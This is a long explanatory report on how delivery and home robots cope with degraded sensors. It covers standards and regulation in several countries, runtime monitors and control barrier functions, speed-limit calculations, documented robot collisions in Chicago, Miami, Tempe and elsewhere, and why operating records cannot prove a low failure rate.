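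The draft divides environmental sensing into sensing objects and sensing the travel surface, so it treats missing a person and missing the top of a staircase as separate problems. For the sensors, it cites IEC 61496, with its black test cylinders, and the more flexible IEC TS 62998-1. The clauses on environmental conditions and on localisation and navigation each have a part on verification and validation. No clause heading refers to degraded sensors. Tests with a dirty lens or a low sun could belong under environmental conditions, but the headings don't show how demanding such tests would be.

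The draft defines "allowed contact" as any contact that the manufacturer permits, and has separate clauses for collisions and for physical contact during interaction. A robot that helps someone stand up has to touch them, but a delivery robot has no need to brush against a stranger. Because the manufacturer makes this choice, an assessor needs to check that the permitted contact is appropriate for everyone nearby, not just the robot's customers. Under the draft, designers who use an older standard's figures for how fast people approach a machine must also consider whether those figures suit elderly people and children.

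A European annex links the draft's clauses to the Machinery Regulation. Following the standard could eventually make it easier to obtain the CE mark, but only once the EU formally recognises the published edition.

### ISO 25874 and UL 3300

ISO 25874, *Robotics — Safety requirements*, is at a much earlier stage and was a working draft in April 2026. Although it is meant to contain safety requirements common to industrial and service robots, its scope excludes robots covered by ISO 13482 or the main industrial robot standard. As drafted, it might therefore matter most for machines that fall between the two. Its scope allows for service robot users of any age or ability. It also excludes severe conditions such as extreme climates, which limits its usefulness for robots working outdoors in deep winter.

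UL 3300 is a North American safety standard for robots used in service, communication, information, education and entertainment. No federal law requires home robot makers to follow it, though a retailer or insurer may ask for certification. A certificate would support a maker's safety argument, but anyone relying on it would need to know what lighting and surfaces the sensors were tested with.

### Pavements in the United States

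States began passing laws on "personal delivery devices" in 2017, starting with Virginia. These laws typically limit weight and speed and require brakes, lights, an identification number and insurance. Pennsylvania's 2020 law, for example, allows a robot weighing 550 pounds (about 250 kg) without cargo to travel at 12 mph in pedestrian areas. It would then have about 3,600 joules of kinetic energy, about 240 times as much as the example robot. Such a robot needs to detect people from much further away, so weight and speed limits don't replace evidence about its sensors.

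Cities can add their own permit requirements. Chicago's delivery robot pilot will end in May 2027 unless the City Council acts. The city's transportation department and its business affairs and consumer protection department run the pilot jointly, and the companies hold "emerging business" permits. The Spokesman-Review's *Food delivery robots shatter 2 Chicago bus shelters* reports that a Serve Robotics robot and a Coco Robotics robot each smashed a bus shelter's glass panel within a week. The departments confirmed both collisions, said they were in contact with the companies to find out why they happened, and noted that the companies must pay for repairs. The mayor said the pilot was serving its purpose by showing what needed improvement.

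That fairly describes a pilot, but it also means that pedestrians and bus passengers are present while the city finds out. Failure to detect clean glass is one of the best-known weaknesses of cameras and lidar. It is still unknown whether the robots' sensors missed the panels, but a city could ask for an inexpensive test against a glass shelter before it issues a permit.

### Estonia and Japan

In Estonia, a robot must make sure that a crossing is safe, give way and not endanger other road users, according to Maria Pashkevich of the Transport Administration, who described the rules to ERR News after the Tallinn collision. These duties concern the robot's behaviour, so the company can choose any sensors that let the robot meet them.

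Rules of this kind don't go out of date when sensors change, and they cover causes that nobody has listed. However, a regulator normally learns that a robot cannot meet the duty only when the robot breaches it, as may have happened in Tallinn. If the operator there had been required to show beforehand that the robot could read aligned signals in the dark, it might have found the problem before the incident involving the bus.

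Since April 2023, Japan's Road Traffic Act has included a category for remotely operated small vehicles. They may use pavements at up to 6 km/h, must fit within 120 cm by 70 cm by 120 cm, and need an emergency stop device. The operator must notify the prefecture's public safety commission but does not need a permit. The speed and size limits reduce the harm a collision can cause, and the emergency stop lets a bystander halt the robot, but meeting these requirements does not show that the robot can detect a person in dark clothing.

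### Testing and accident reports

The Machinery Regulation, the Omnibus and the Estonian duties that Pashkevich described do not require a maker to test a robot with a dirty lens, a frozen picture or the sun in view. A maker may still have to run these tests if its risk assessment identifies those hazards. But the maker writes that assessment and chooses the tests, so two companies with the same camera could submit very different evidence and both meet the law.

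Duties to report accidents do exist, but they depend on the product and on the harm:

- Under the EU's General Product Safety Regulation, makers of consumer products must report accidents that cause death or serious harm to health. This is relevant to a home robot, but less clearly to one that only a delivery company operates.
- In the United States, makers of consumer products must tell the Consumer Product Safety Commission about defects that could create a substantial hazard, and about products that pose an unreasonable risk of serious injury or death.
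- Japan's Consumer Product Safety Act requires makers and importers to report serious accidents within ten days of learning about them.
- In Estonia, the operator of a delivery robot must notify the emergency centre of any injury it is able to recognise.
- By August 2028, EU makers of high-risk machinery should have a duty to report serious incidents.

The consumer laws concern serious harm or the risk of it, and the Estonian duty depends on a visible injury. If a robot drives at a glass door and stops only when its bumper touches the frame, its sensors may have a serious weakness, but these rules probably don't require anyone to report the incident.

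Even injuries can go unrecorded. Pashkevich said that the Estonian accident register contained no accidents with casualties involving delivery robots, but that some incidents might never have reached the police. In Chicago, a man said he needed stitches and a tetanus shot after tripping over a Serve robot. A Serve representative said he had walked away with no visible marks, though the company later processed a claim. Companies report incidents to the city of Chicago, and the records include a robot recovered from a canal and three that somebody had flipped over. These reports are useful, but they depend on what the company noticed and how it described it.

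### Should the rules be stricter?

Social Europe's *Simpler AI Rules Must Not Mean Weaker Safety for Europe’s Workers* argues for stronger law. In its hypothetical example, a forklift's AI emergency brake fails to recognise a colleague stepping out from behind boxes. The driver brakes in time, but nobody can later establish whether the sensors, the training data or the AI system was at fault. The article criticises the Omnibus for taking machinery out of the AI Act's directly binding regime before equivalent requirements existed, and argues that voluntary standards cannot create protections missing from the law.

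This criticism is partly overstated. The AI Act's high-risk duties were originally due to apply by August 2027, but the Omnibus postponed them to 2 August 2028, including for products that stayed under the act. Moving machinery to another list creates no extra gap unless the Commission is late. In the meantime, the Machinery Regulation requires self-evolving safety systems to record data about their safety decisions, which would help investigate the forklift case if the brake fell into that category. The stronger objection is that many learned systems may fall outside it.

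People who think existing law is sufficient can point out that self-assessment is still a legal duty. The law firm Taylor Wessing (2026) advises makers that, until harmonised standards appear, they must base risk assessments on current technical standards and, to avoid liability, consider the state of science and technology. If a robot hit a glass door, its maker would find it hard to claim that depth cameras were not known to fail to detect glass.

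Civil liability adds some pressure. The new EU Product Liability Directive, which covers products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, treats software as a product and lets courts order companies to disclose evidence. Detailed rules could, however, write the wrong test into law. For example, requiring every robot to pass the black-cylinder test could divert effort from the conditions in which its camera actually fails.

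Liability works poorly for small or hard-to-trace harms. People seldom sue over a bruise, and passengers who fall inside a bus may not know that a robot was involved. Makers also learn little from one another's near misses if nobody has to report them. But requiring outside approval for every home and pavement robot would achieve less than one might expect, because without an agreed test for degraded sensing, the assessor would largely be checking the maker's own choices.

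There is a more convincing case for two narrower duties. Companies would have to state the light, weather and surfaces in which the maker has tested the sensors, and report unplanned contacts and sensor-related near misses as well as serious injuries. Both duties would add little cost for a careful company, since it needs the same information to run its fleet.

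## How can a robot notice that its sensors have degraded, and what should it do?

A runtime monitor is a component that checks whether a robot's sensor data and decisions are still trustworthy while the robot is working. Simple monitors almost always detect a dead or frozen camera, but they seldom detect when the software misreads a sharp image, as probably happened in Tallinn. After a monitor raises an alarm, the robot still has to do something safe wherever it is.

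### Checks from simple to learned

| Check | Missing data | Late data | Wrong data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heartbeat and timestamps | Yes | Yes | No |
| Frozen-frame check | No | Yes, if the picture repeats | No |
| Image-quality score | Yes | No | Only if the picture looks bad |
| Agreement between sensors | Yes | Sometimes | Yes, unless both are wrong |
| Agreement with a prediction | Yes | Yes, if something moves | Yes, unless the error is consistent |
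| Detector of unfamiliar input | Yes | No | Only if the picture looks unusual |

A camera that runs at 30 frames a second should deliver a picture every 33 milliseconds. A heartbeat check raises an alarm if nothing arrives for, say, 100 milliseconds. Comparing each picture's timestamp with the current time also catches pictures that arrive regularly but are old. The timestamp has to record when the picture was taken. If the computer adds it on arrival, the comparison will miss a half-second delay in a queue beforehand.

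A frozen picture passes both checks if the software keeps resending it with a new timestamp. But two real pictures almost never match in every pixel, even in an empty room, because their random noise differs. A few identical frames in a row are therefore strong evidence of a fault. This check can fail on depth images if a filter keeps old values at some pixels while the others keep changing.

Image-quality scores measure properties such as brightness, sharpness or how natural a picture looks. *Safety-Critical Camera Reliability Monitoring for ADAS via Degradation-Aware Uncertainty Pattern Analysis* (Aher, 2026) tested three standard scores on driving photographs, adding twelve degradations, such as fog, blur and dirt, at increasing severity. Seven of the degradations became severe enough to cost an object detector a fifth of its accuracy. None of the three scores gave a warning before that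 point, and neither did the detector's own confidence. One reason is that a small blemish can hide a pedestrian while barely changing the statistics of the whole picture.

A robot can detect some sensor errors by comparing two sensors. At a glass door, for example, a stereo camera might measure 3 m to the furniture behind the glass while an ultrasonic sensor measures 1 m to the glass. The robot can tell that at least one sensor is wrong about the nearest obstacle, but not which one, so it should use the shorter distance for an obstacle ahead.

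The difficulty is choosing how much disagreement to allow. Suppose the difference between two healthy sensors' readings follows a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 3 cm. An alarm set at 9 cm would go off by chance in 0.27% of comparisons, or about 97 times an hour at ten comparisons a second. An alarm set at 15 cm would go off by chance about once in 48 hours, but it would let errors of 10 cm pass. Real sensors produce large errors more often than a normal distribution predicts, so they would cause more false alarms.

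A robot can also compare what it observes with what it should observe. When the example robot turns at one radian per second, its picture should shift by about 21 pixels from one frame to the next. If the wheel sensors measure a turn and the picture stays still, either the picture has frozen or the wheels are slipping.

*Reliability-Guided RGB-D Sensor Fusion for Glare-Resilient Navigation Costmaps* (Tsai, 2026) used a similar comparison to train a glare monitor on a real wheeled robot. Tsai aligned five successive depth images, using positions from a separate lidar, and took the median distance at each point as the reference. Readings further from the reference got lower reliability labels, with an allowance for ordinary noise, which Tsai put at about 1.8 cm at 2 m and 6.7 cm at 4 m. Tsai then trained a small neural network on these labels to predict the reliability of every pixel.

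In severe glare, 45.2% of the camera's raw depth readings disagreed with an independent map. Among the readings that passed the filter, the share was 5.4%. (Tsai's records lack the pixel counts behind these percentages, so it isn't clear how precise they are.)

Glare is easier to detect than glass or mirrors because it changes as the robot moves. The distances to a chair behind clean glass and to a reflection in a mirror are consistent from every viewpoint. Tsai acknowledges that some labels may be wrong at transparent surfaces and that large mirrors can still cause the method to fail.

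A detector of unfamiliar input measures how much a picture differs from a collection of clean ones. In Aher's test, which rated severity from 0 to 1, such a detector gave a warning 0.19 units before the object detector failed. Aher's own monitor, a network trained only on artificially degraded pictures, had an average lead of 0.47 units. It also recognised real fog, rain and snow with a balanced accuracy of 84.2%.

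The lead of 0.47 measures severity rather than time, so it doesn't guarantee an early warning. A splash of mud can reach full severity in an instant. The monitor also seems too sensitive to some degradations. For image compression the lead was 0.9, so the alarm must have gone off at a severity of 0.1 or less. At that severity, Aher's formula gives a health score of at least 0.92, well above the alarm threshold of 0.8.

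The monitor also raised alarms for all twelve degradations, including the five that never pushed the object detector to the failure point. Those alarms were unnecessary for that detector, though they might be necessary for another. Aher's tables do not include the share of clean pictures that trigger an alarm, which an operator would need to know before installing the monitor.

### Two ways to turn uncertainty into a guarantee

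To set how far the robot stays from an obstacle, the planning software needs an estimate of how wrong the measured distance could be, and an alarm doesn't provide one.

Conformal prediction calculates an error margin from past mistakes. The maker collects n distance readings for which it knows the true distance, and works out by how much each reading was too long. It sorts these errors from smallest to largest and takes the one at position k as the margin:

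k = (n + 1) × (1 − α), rounded up

Here α is the share of errors the maker will accept. With 99 readings and α = 0.1, k is 90. If the 90th smallest error is 4 cm, the robot subtracts 4 cm from each new reading. There is then at least a 90% chance that the obstacle is no closer than the corrected distance.

This method is attractive because it assumes nothing about the shape of the error distribution. But it does assume that new readings come from the same mix of conditions as the calibration data. Sensor degradation breaks that assumption. At 2 m, the example robot's depth error is about 1.3 cm when the stereo match is good and 13 cm when the match is off by a whole pixel. A 4 cm margin calculated from readings of well-textured walls would not cover the 13 cm error. The maker could prepare separate margins for night, rain or a dirty lens, but a monitor would then have to choose the right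 one.

Even when the assumption holds, the guarantee only covers the error rate averaged over all readings. A robot with a 90% guarantee could be wrong at every glass door as long as it is right in the corridors. At 30 readings a second, a 10% error rate means an average of three bad readings a second. To reduce the rate to one in a million, the maker would need at least 999,999 calibration readings, and neighbouring video frames are too similar to count as separate evidence.

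The second approach limits what the robot may do. A control barrier function is a number h that is positive while the robot is safe and falls to zero at the edge of danger. Software between the planner and the wheels adjusts each command so that h cannot fall too quickly:

rate of change of h ≥ −a × h

For a robot driving straight at an obstacle, h can be the remaining distance, which shrinks at the robot's own speed. The rule then becomes speed ≤ a × distance. With a = 0.25 per second, the value that Ravichandran, Snyder and colleagues (2026), in *Contextual Safety Reasoning and Grounding for Open-World Robots*, chose for their system, a robot 2 m away may travel at 0.5 m/s. (This simple version assumes that the robot can change speed instantly, so a real one also needs an allowance for braking.)

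A measurement-robust control barrier function adds a penalty for sensor error. If the measured position is never wrong by more than ε, the robot stays safe as long as its command u satisfies:

rate of change of h − ε × (A + B × |u|) ≥ −a × h

The robot calculates h and its rate of change from the measured position. A and B describe how much the terms in the rule could change if that position were slightly wrong. In the head-on example, the rule reduces to speed ≤ a × (measured distance − ε). With an ε of 20 cm, the robot's speed limit at a measured distance of 2 m falls from 0.5 to 0.45 m/s.

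The guarantee fails if the error exceeds ε. Suppose a glass door is 1 m ahead of the robot and a wall behind the door is 5 m ahead. The camera measures 5 m, so the rule allows 0.25 × (5 − 0.2) = 1.2 m/s, which is more than the robot's top speed. The robot can drive into the door at full speed while obeying the rule. Setting ε to 4 m would cover this error but prevent the robot from moving whenever the measured distance was less than 4 m.

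In *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026) learned the possible errors from data instead of assuming a fixed bound. In their simulated driving tests, the software computed which positions of the car were consistent with its vision system's output, and acted as if the car were in the riskiest one. This kept the car safe in 33 of 45 scenarios in which the original system had failed, and added only 2.8% to the average completion time. The other twelve may have failed because the learned model did not cover the actual error.

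Ravichandran and colleagues addressed missed hazards with a robot that uses a vision-language model, which interprets images and answers in text, to find things such as wet-floor signs and rows of traffic cones. A barrier function then keeps the robot away from them. The system avoided the hazard in 28 of 30 simulated runs designed to lead the robot into danger, and in 13 of 15 runs with a real four-legged robot. The failures came from missed hazards, wrong rules about them or errors in locating them, and none came from the barrier function.

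They also calculated that the robot would complete at least 90% of its journeys safely if their estimate of the model's detection rate was right. That estimate came from 100 images sampled from their experimental setup, so it may not hold in a darker building or with a dirty lens. Fifteen real runs are too few to test the 90% figure. The model also took 4.1 seconds to process each image, long enough for the example robot to travel 4.1 m.

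Zheng, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *CRA*, gave objects a continuous risk score instead of sorting them into safe and unsafe. Their continuous risk assessment considers an object's motion, whether it could fall, how sharp it is and how hot it looks. Each factor gets a score r between 0 and 1. If the robot's confidence c in a low score is poor, the software moves that score towards a default of 0.25:

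adjusted score = r + (1 − c) × (0.25 − r)

A factor with a score of 0.05 and a confidence of 0.4 therefore rises to 0.17. If the robot has no usable evidence for any of the four factors, the combined risk is 1 − 0.75⁴, or 0.68. A static object scored only 0.45 to 0.46 in one of Zheng and colleagues' tests, so a lack of evidence makes the robot more cautious. The robot's confidence in stored estimates also falls as they age, which helps with late data. But the default applies only to objects the robot has detected, so it would not help with an unseen glass door. Zheng and colleagues tested navigation only in simulation and did not degrade the sensors.

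### Slowing down and switching sensors

If a robot can see reliably for only a short distance, it has to be able to stop within that distance:

stopping distance = speed × reaction time + speed² / (2 × braking)

Solving for speed gives the limit. With t for reaction time, b for braking and d for the distance the robot can see reliably:

maximum speed = √(b²t² + 2bd) − bt

For the example robot, t is 0.3 seconds and b is 2 m/s². If reliable sight shrinks to 0.4 m, the limit is √(0.36 + 1.6) − 0.6, or 0.8 m/s. This leaves no margin and assumes that the obstacle stands still. The last column below allows for someone who walks towards the robot at 1.6 m/s until it has stopped:

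| Reliable sight | Speed limit, still obstacle | Speed limit, approaching person |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 m | 1.0 m/s (top speed) | 1.0 m/s (top speed) |
| 1.5 m | 1.0 m/s (top speed) | 0.79 m/s |
| 1.0 m | 1.0 m/s (top speed) | 0.43 m/s |
| 0.55 m | 1.0 m/s | 0.06 m/s |
| 0.4 m | 0.8 m/s | None |
| 0.2 m | 0.48 m/s | None |

If the robot can see only 0.4 m ahead, the person covers 0.48 m during its reaction time and reaches the robot before it starts to brake. No speed limit can prevent that contact, so the robot has to move slowly enough for the contact to be harmless. Late data lowers the speed limits further. If a delay raises the reaction time to 0.5 seconds, the limit for a still obstacle 0.4 m away falls from 0.8 to 0.61 m/s.

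Tsai's robot reduced its maximum speed from 0.50 to 0.15 m/s when more than 40% of its depth pixels were unreliable. In severe glare, it collided in 1 of 105 runs, compared with 14 of 98 for a standard mapping system, and reached its goal in 91.4% of runs instead of 28.6%. The comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from slowing down, because Tsai's robot also had a reliability filter. The filter probably accounts for most of it, since the slow mode lasted only 3.5 seconds per run.

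Because the 40% rule counts pixels anywhere in the picture, a narrow glass panel directly ahead may affect too few pixels to trigger it. As a second precaution, the robot doesn't treat rejected readings as free floor. A spot it has never measured stays unknown, and the robot will not drive there. But a spot it measured as free before the glare began stays free on the map, even if someone then steps into it. Tsai's tests used static surroundings, so they did not cover this case.

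Changing to another sensor can keep the robot working at normal speed. *FIRE-LIVWO* (2026) describes a system that tracks a robot's position using a camera, lidar and motion sensors. In a smoke-filled tunnel, the system added radar when its score for the camera image fell below a threshold. Elsewhere, it added wheel measurements when the tunnel's shape gave the lidar too little information. The added sensors help the robot track its position, but wheel measurements cannot detect a person.

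A robot can also replace missing depth readings with estimates. *Bootstrap Perception Under Hardware Depth Failure for Indoor Robot Navigation* (2026) uses a neural network to estimate depth from the colour image when a time-of-flight camera loses most of its pixels, and uses the pixels that still work to set the scale. A version specialised for corridors matched the success rate of perfect depth in simulation and had no collisions. However, only 8.8% of that version's close-range estimates were within a factor of 1.25 of the true distance, against 70.7% for a more general version. A robot can evidently get along a corridor with poor close-range depth, but it has to stop for people at that range.

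### A robot on a railway line

On the evening of 15 January 2026, a Brightline passenger train in Miami destroyed a delivery robot belonging to Coco Robotics. Nobody was hurt. Fox Business' *SEE IT* quotes a witness who said the robot had been on the track for about 15 minutes, and that a delivery driver had contacted Coco to say where it was. The train arrived within minutes of that call. (Local 10's *Delivery robot hit by Brightline train after getting stuck on tracks* (2026) places a similar crash in Fort Lauderdale on the Friday, probably a confused report of the same event.)

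Coco told Fox Business that the robot had "experienced a rare hardware failure" while crossing. Coco did not say which part had failed, so it is unclear whether a camera or depth sensor was involved. In a letter of 28 January, the US congressman Jimmy Patronis (2026) asked the National Transportation Safety Board whether it planned to investigate. There appears to be no public reply or independent finding, which leaves Coco's statement as the only account of the cause.

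Whatever failed, the robot stopped on a railway track, where standing still was dangerous. A train at speed may need more than a kilometre to stop, according to The Straits Times' *Uber Eats delivery robot stuck on track loses high-speed stand-off with train*. At 100 km/h, a train covers a kilometre in 36 seconds, so a warning has to reach the driver more than 36 seconds before the train would reach the robot.

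How a robot should respond to a degraded sensor has to depend on where it is. Before entering a railway crossing, it can test its motors, brakes, sensors and radio link, and wait if any result is doubtful. If a sensor fails halfway across, creeping to the far side may be safer than stopping, provided the bumper still works and the speed is low enough that a collision would be harmless. A robot that can't move needs a way to alert the railway.

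### Remote help and false alarms

Coco says that human "safety pilots" monitor its robots in real time. The reports do not say when the pilots noticed the stranded robot or whether anyone contacted the railway. A remote operator can't drive a robot whose motors have failed, and someone sent to move it may not arrive before the next train. The company therefore needs the railway's emergency number as well as people monitoring its robots.

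Remote control is also too slow to prevent an imminent collision. If the video takes 0.3 seconds to arrive, the operator takes one second to react, and the command takes 0.1 seconds to reach the robot, the example robot travels 1.4 m at full speed before it begins to brake. The operator may be looking through the same smeared lens that caused the alarm. Remote help works best when the robot has already reached a safe place and needs someone to decide what to do next.

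False alarms waste robots' and operators' time. Ten needless halts an hour, at 30 seconds each, take up about 8% of a robot's working time. If an operator has to clear each halt, a fleet of 1,000 robots occupies 83 operators full time. Even an accurate monitor can produce mostly false alarms when real problems are rare. If a monitor flags 95% of degraded moments and 1% of healthy ones, and the robot's sensors are degraded 0.5% of the time, only about a third of the flagged moments are real problems. Operators who see mostly false alarms may start dismissing the real ones.

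Rejecting too many individual readings can also keep a robot from reaching its goal. In Tsai's tests in severe glare, a strict filter that kept only high-confidence stereo readings missed 0.8% of the occupied map squares, compared with 1.8% for Tsai's method. But it identified only 41% of the free floor, and the robot reached its goal in 55.1% of runs, compared with 91.4% using Tsai's method.

Waiting for several bad frames before raising an alarm reduces false alarms but adds to the reaction time. Five frames at 30 a second take 0.17 seconds, in which the robot travels 17 cm at full speed. It is often better for the robot to slow down slightly at the first doubtful frame, and to halt or call an operator only if the problem lasts. A needless drop from 1.0 to 0.8 m/s for ten seconds delays the example robot by two seconds, while a needless halt delays it by 30 seconds.

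## What does the operating record show, and how much running would prove safety?

Companies that run delivery robots tend to answer questions about safety by citing large totals of miles or deliveries, which prove less than they seem to. To show that its robots average less than one dangerous failure per million hours, a company has to run them for about three million hours without one, while the software and surroundings stay much the same. The companies in the cases below don't report operating hours, and most public information about accidents comes from the companies, witnesses and lawsuits.

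### The Chicago bus shelters

Robots from Serve Robotics and Coco Robotics smashed two bus shelters in Chicago in March 2026. Neither company gave a cause at first, but both have since told a newspaper that the glass was hard for their sensors to detect. Neither appears to have published an investigation report, and there seems to be no independent finding on the cause.

Serve's chief executive, Ali Kashani, says in the Chicago Sun-Times' *Delivery robots still learning from ‘edge cases,’ scientists say* (2026) that three sensors failed at once and that the robot's video shows how hard the glass was to see. The AI Incident Database's *Incident 1567* (2026) reports more specifically that all three sensor systems failed to detect the glass wall. So the sensors were probably working but couldn't register the glass, which is a performance limitation rather than three simultaneous faults. Kashani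 called the event unusual because one sensor normally catches what another misses. He did not name the three sensors, but if they all rely on light, a joint failure at clean glass is less surprising.

Failing to detect the glass explains why the robot didn't stop, but not why it turned. Popular Science describes a video in which the robot is almost halfway past the shelter when it suddenly veers into it. The software may have treated the inside of the shelter as open pavement, but that is a guess.

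Carl Hansen, a vice president at Coco, told the Sun-Times that dull weather had made the glass hard to detect and that a remote operator had chosen to steer round a shelter post and through the shelter. He added that this "was not a sensor malfunction", which doesn't rule out a performance limitation. Coco had recently begun adopting a system that works out a robot's position from camera images, but it told Popular Science that the cause had nothing to do with geolocation.

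Even the times of the crashes are uncertain. The Sun-Times reports that Serve's robot crashed at about 4 p.m. and Coco's at about 8:30 a.m. However, Government Technology's *Food Delivery Robots Shatter Bus Shelters in Chicago* puts Serve's crash in the morning, and a local report in the AI Incident Database puts Coco's at about 4 p.m. The Sun-Times probably swapped the two times, but anyone reconstructing how the light fell on each pane would need to confirm this first.

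Serve has since made its robots slow down near bus shelters. Coco has told its operators never to drive through one, however clear the way looks. That rule is sensible because it doesn't depend on seeing the glass. But neither measure would help at a glass door or a shop window. Vijay Kumar, dean of engineering at the University of Pennsylvania, told the Sun-Times that dirt and snow make shelter glass easier to detect in winter, and that a rainstorm can make it transparent again. A robot that passes a shelter safely all winter could therefore still hit it in spring.

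### Injuries in Jersey City, Philadelphia and Tempe

On 22 October 2025, a cyclist in Jersey City collided with a delivery robot made by Avride. He suffered a concussion and a broken collarbone, according to Newsweek's *Bicyclist to Sue After Crash With Robot That Allegedly Tried to Flee* (2026). A witness told News 12 that the robot had pulled into the street directly in front of the cyclist. Avride, which says on its website that collisions with people and obstacles are "out of the question", declined to comment on the crash because of the legal dispute.

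Nobody has said publicly whether the robot's sensors detected the cyclist. They may have missed him, or the software may have misjudged his speed or given him too little room. The crash happened about an hour before sunset, so glare is another possibility, but none of these reports mentions it. The cyclist's lawyer said in May 2026 that a lawsuit would be filed soon. The lawsuit could bring out the robot's sensor records, which would be better evidence than any witness's account of whether the robot detected him.

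In April 2026 another Avride robot bumped into a pedestrian from behind in Philadelphia. *An Uber delivery bot bumped into her* (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026) reports her saying that it came at her once or twice more. Poor light could have contributed, since it was about 7:50 p.m. and she was wearing dark clothes, but Avride says that its sensors don't rely on lighting and that the robot was completing a turn it had already started. If so, the weakness may lie in how the robot checks its path during a turn. Newsweek reports that the following month an Avride robot entered a crossing in the city against a stop signal, as Starship's did in Tallinn, and collided with a truck. The report gives no cause.

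The best-documented injury happened at Arizona State University in Tempe in September 2023, when a Starship robot reversed into a 73-year-old parking attendant and knocked her down. The university police report, *Starship Robot Vs Ped Incident* (Van Buhler, 2023), describes security footage from two angles. The robot first stopped and backed up as a car tried to enter the car park. Later it set off again, the attendant walked behind it, and it suddenly reversed into her and kept going as she fell. It then drove forward a few feet and reversed towards her again, but stopped before reaching her.

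The first reversal looks like a response to the car. Van Buhler saw nothing in front of the robot that would explain the reversal in which it struck her, although his wording could also refer to the later reversal. The footage can't show what the robot's sensors detected behind it. Starship told Van Buhler that retrieving the robot's own recording would take about a day, but the copy of the report that the university released in July 2026 contains no follow-up.

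*Robot delivery gone wrong* (Fox 10 Phoenix, 2026) describes the attendant's lawsuit, which blames defective software and sensors. The lawsuit also alleges that a remote operator either failed to intervene or steered the robot into her. These allegations point to different causes. If the operator reversed the robot into her, the case may provide little evidence about its autonomous driving.

These injuries show that a slow robot can still do serious harm. In *Crash test-based assessment of injury risks for adults and children*, Paez-Granados and Billard (2022) drove a service robot into adult and child dummies at 3.1 m/s. They estimated a 50% risk of serious chest injury for a child and a 33% risk of a broken shin for an adult. Both also risked severe head injuries from hitting the ground. Keeping the closing speed under 1.5 m/s was one way to reduce the risk of impact injuries below 5%.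 A robot at 5 mph (2.2 m/s) exceeds that speed even if the person is standing still, and an approaching cyclist can make the closing speed much higher.

### Home robots

Public records contain even less about home robots. The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) publishes recalls, but two recent ones for cleaning robots concern heat. CPSC's *Aiper Seagull Pro Cordless Robotic Pool Vacuum Cleaners Recalled* (2025) covers about 32,660 pool cleaners with an adapter that can overheat, and CPSC's *Wybotics Recalls Robotic Pool Vacuums Due to Burn and Fire Hazards* (2026) covers about 5,000 with faulty batteries. The lack of similar recalls for navigation faults is weak evidence that home robots navigate safely, because a robot that fails to detect a toddler's hand may show no damage to examine afterwards, unlike one whose battery overheats.

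*Furniture and television tip-over injuries to children* explains that the commission's injury database collects reports from about 100 hospitals, a sample of more than 5,300. If 50 people a year went to an emergency department after tripping over a robot vacuum, the sample would contain about one of them. Hospital coders file each injury by product code, so a researcher would also need a code or note that distinguished the robot from an ordinary vacuum cleaner.

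Robotic lawn mowers are better studied, at least for hedgehogs. *Wildlife Conservation at a Garden Level* tested 18 mowers on dead hedgehogs and found that some models could injure or kill a hedgehog, and that in some runs the mower did not detect a juvenile. But the study could not estimate how often mowers and hedgehogs meet. Tests of how well a robot detects people have the same limitation. They can show how often a sensor misses a person, but the number of accidents also depends on how often the robot encounters somebody in the conditions that cause a miss.

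### Why nobody can calculate an accident rate

Calculating an accident rate requires a count of accidents and a measure of how much the robots ran. For delivery robots, neither is publicly available in a usable form.

The Philadelphia pedestrian made about ten phone calls to find someone who would record her complaint. When The Philadelphia Inquirer asked which federal agency collects such reports, the Consumer Product Safety Commission suggested the road safety agency. That agency replied that a pavement robot is not a motor vehicle and that state or local authorities are responsible. Pennsylvania requires companies to report incidents within 24 hours. Avride did so, making this the state's first officially reported case. The New Jersey Bicycle and Pedestrian Resource Center lists inconsistent incident reporting among the gaps in how cities govern these machines.

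Chicago added delivery robots to its 311 complaints line in December 2025, and a residents' petition has gathered more than 1,000 incident entries. These reports could help identify hazards, but they can't establish an incident rate because several people may report one event, most people report nothing, and those who oppose the robots have more reason to report. Companies also choose what to count. In a statement about a robot's crash into a bus shelter, Serve claimed hundreds of thousands of deliveries "without a single serious incident" (CBS News Chicago, *Delivery robot goes viral after crashing into West Town bus shelter*).

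The totals also come in different units, with Coco reporting miles and Serve reporting deliveries. A news report in the AI Incident Database credits Starship with 1.5 million deliveries by 2021 and more than six million later. A delivery could be 300 metres or three kilometres, and none of these totals shows how much of the running was at night or in low sun. Avride told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it has no public data on incidents or complaints, and it did not tell Newsweek how many robots it operates. The Philadelphia Inquirer gives the company's figure of about 150 pounds for the weight of its robots, while the New Jersey centre says up to 55. At 5 mph, a 150-pound robot has about 170 joules of kinetic energy, and a 55-pound robot has about 62.

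### Three million hours without a failure

Suppose a company did publish its hours. If dangerous failures happen at random at a constant rate of λ per hour, the chance of seeing none in T hours is:

chance of no failure = e^(−λT)

The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean record that long would happen only 5% of the time. Setting the chance to 0.05 gives λT = 3.0, so the bound is 3/T. If one failure does occur, the same reasoning gives 4.74/T, and two give 6.3/T. The table shows how much running different targets need, including the time for a fleet of 2,000 robots that each work eight hours a day:

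| Target, failures per hour | Hours with no failure | Fleet time | Hours if one failure occurs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10⁻⁵ | 300,000 | 19 days | 474,000 |
| 10⁻⁶ | 3 million | 188 days | 4.74 million |
| 10⁻⁷ | 30 million | 5.1 years | 47.4 million |

The second and third rows are the ends of the range that performance level d permits for a safety function. A robot that only just meets its target, with a true rate of one failure per million hours, has only a 5% chance of passing this test by running three million hours without a failure. A robot with a tenth of that failure rate has a 74% chance.

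Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, argued that testing cannot demonstrate the failure rates expected of software in aircraft. By the formula, showing a rate of one failure in a billion hours would take three billion hours, or about 340,000 years for a single system. They also rejected the shortcut of running several separately written programs and multiplying their failure probabilities. This assumes that the programs fail independently, and proving that would take just as much testing. The same objection applies to multiplying the failure probabilities of Serve's three sensors.

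Kalra and Paddock (2016) calculated in *Driving to Safety* that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that their death rate is no higher than the American rate of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 mph would take about twelve and a half years to cover that distance.

### One crash in a million miles

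Of these records, only Coco's allows a similar calculation. In Fox Business' *Delivery robots shatter Chicago bus shelter glass in separate incidents*, the company says its bus shelter crash was its first collision with such a structure in more than a million miles, and that its robots travel at no more than about 5 mph.

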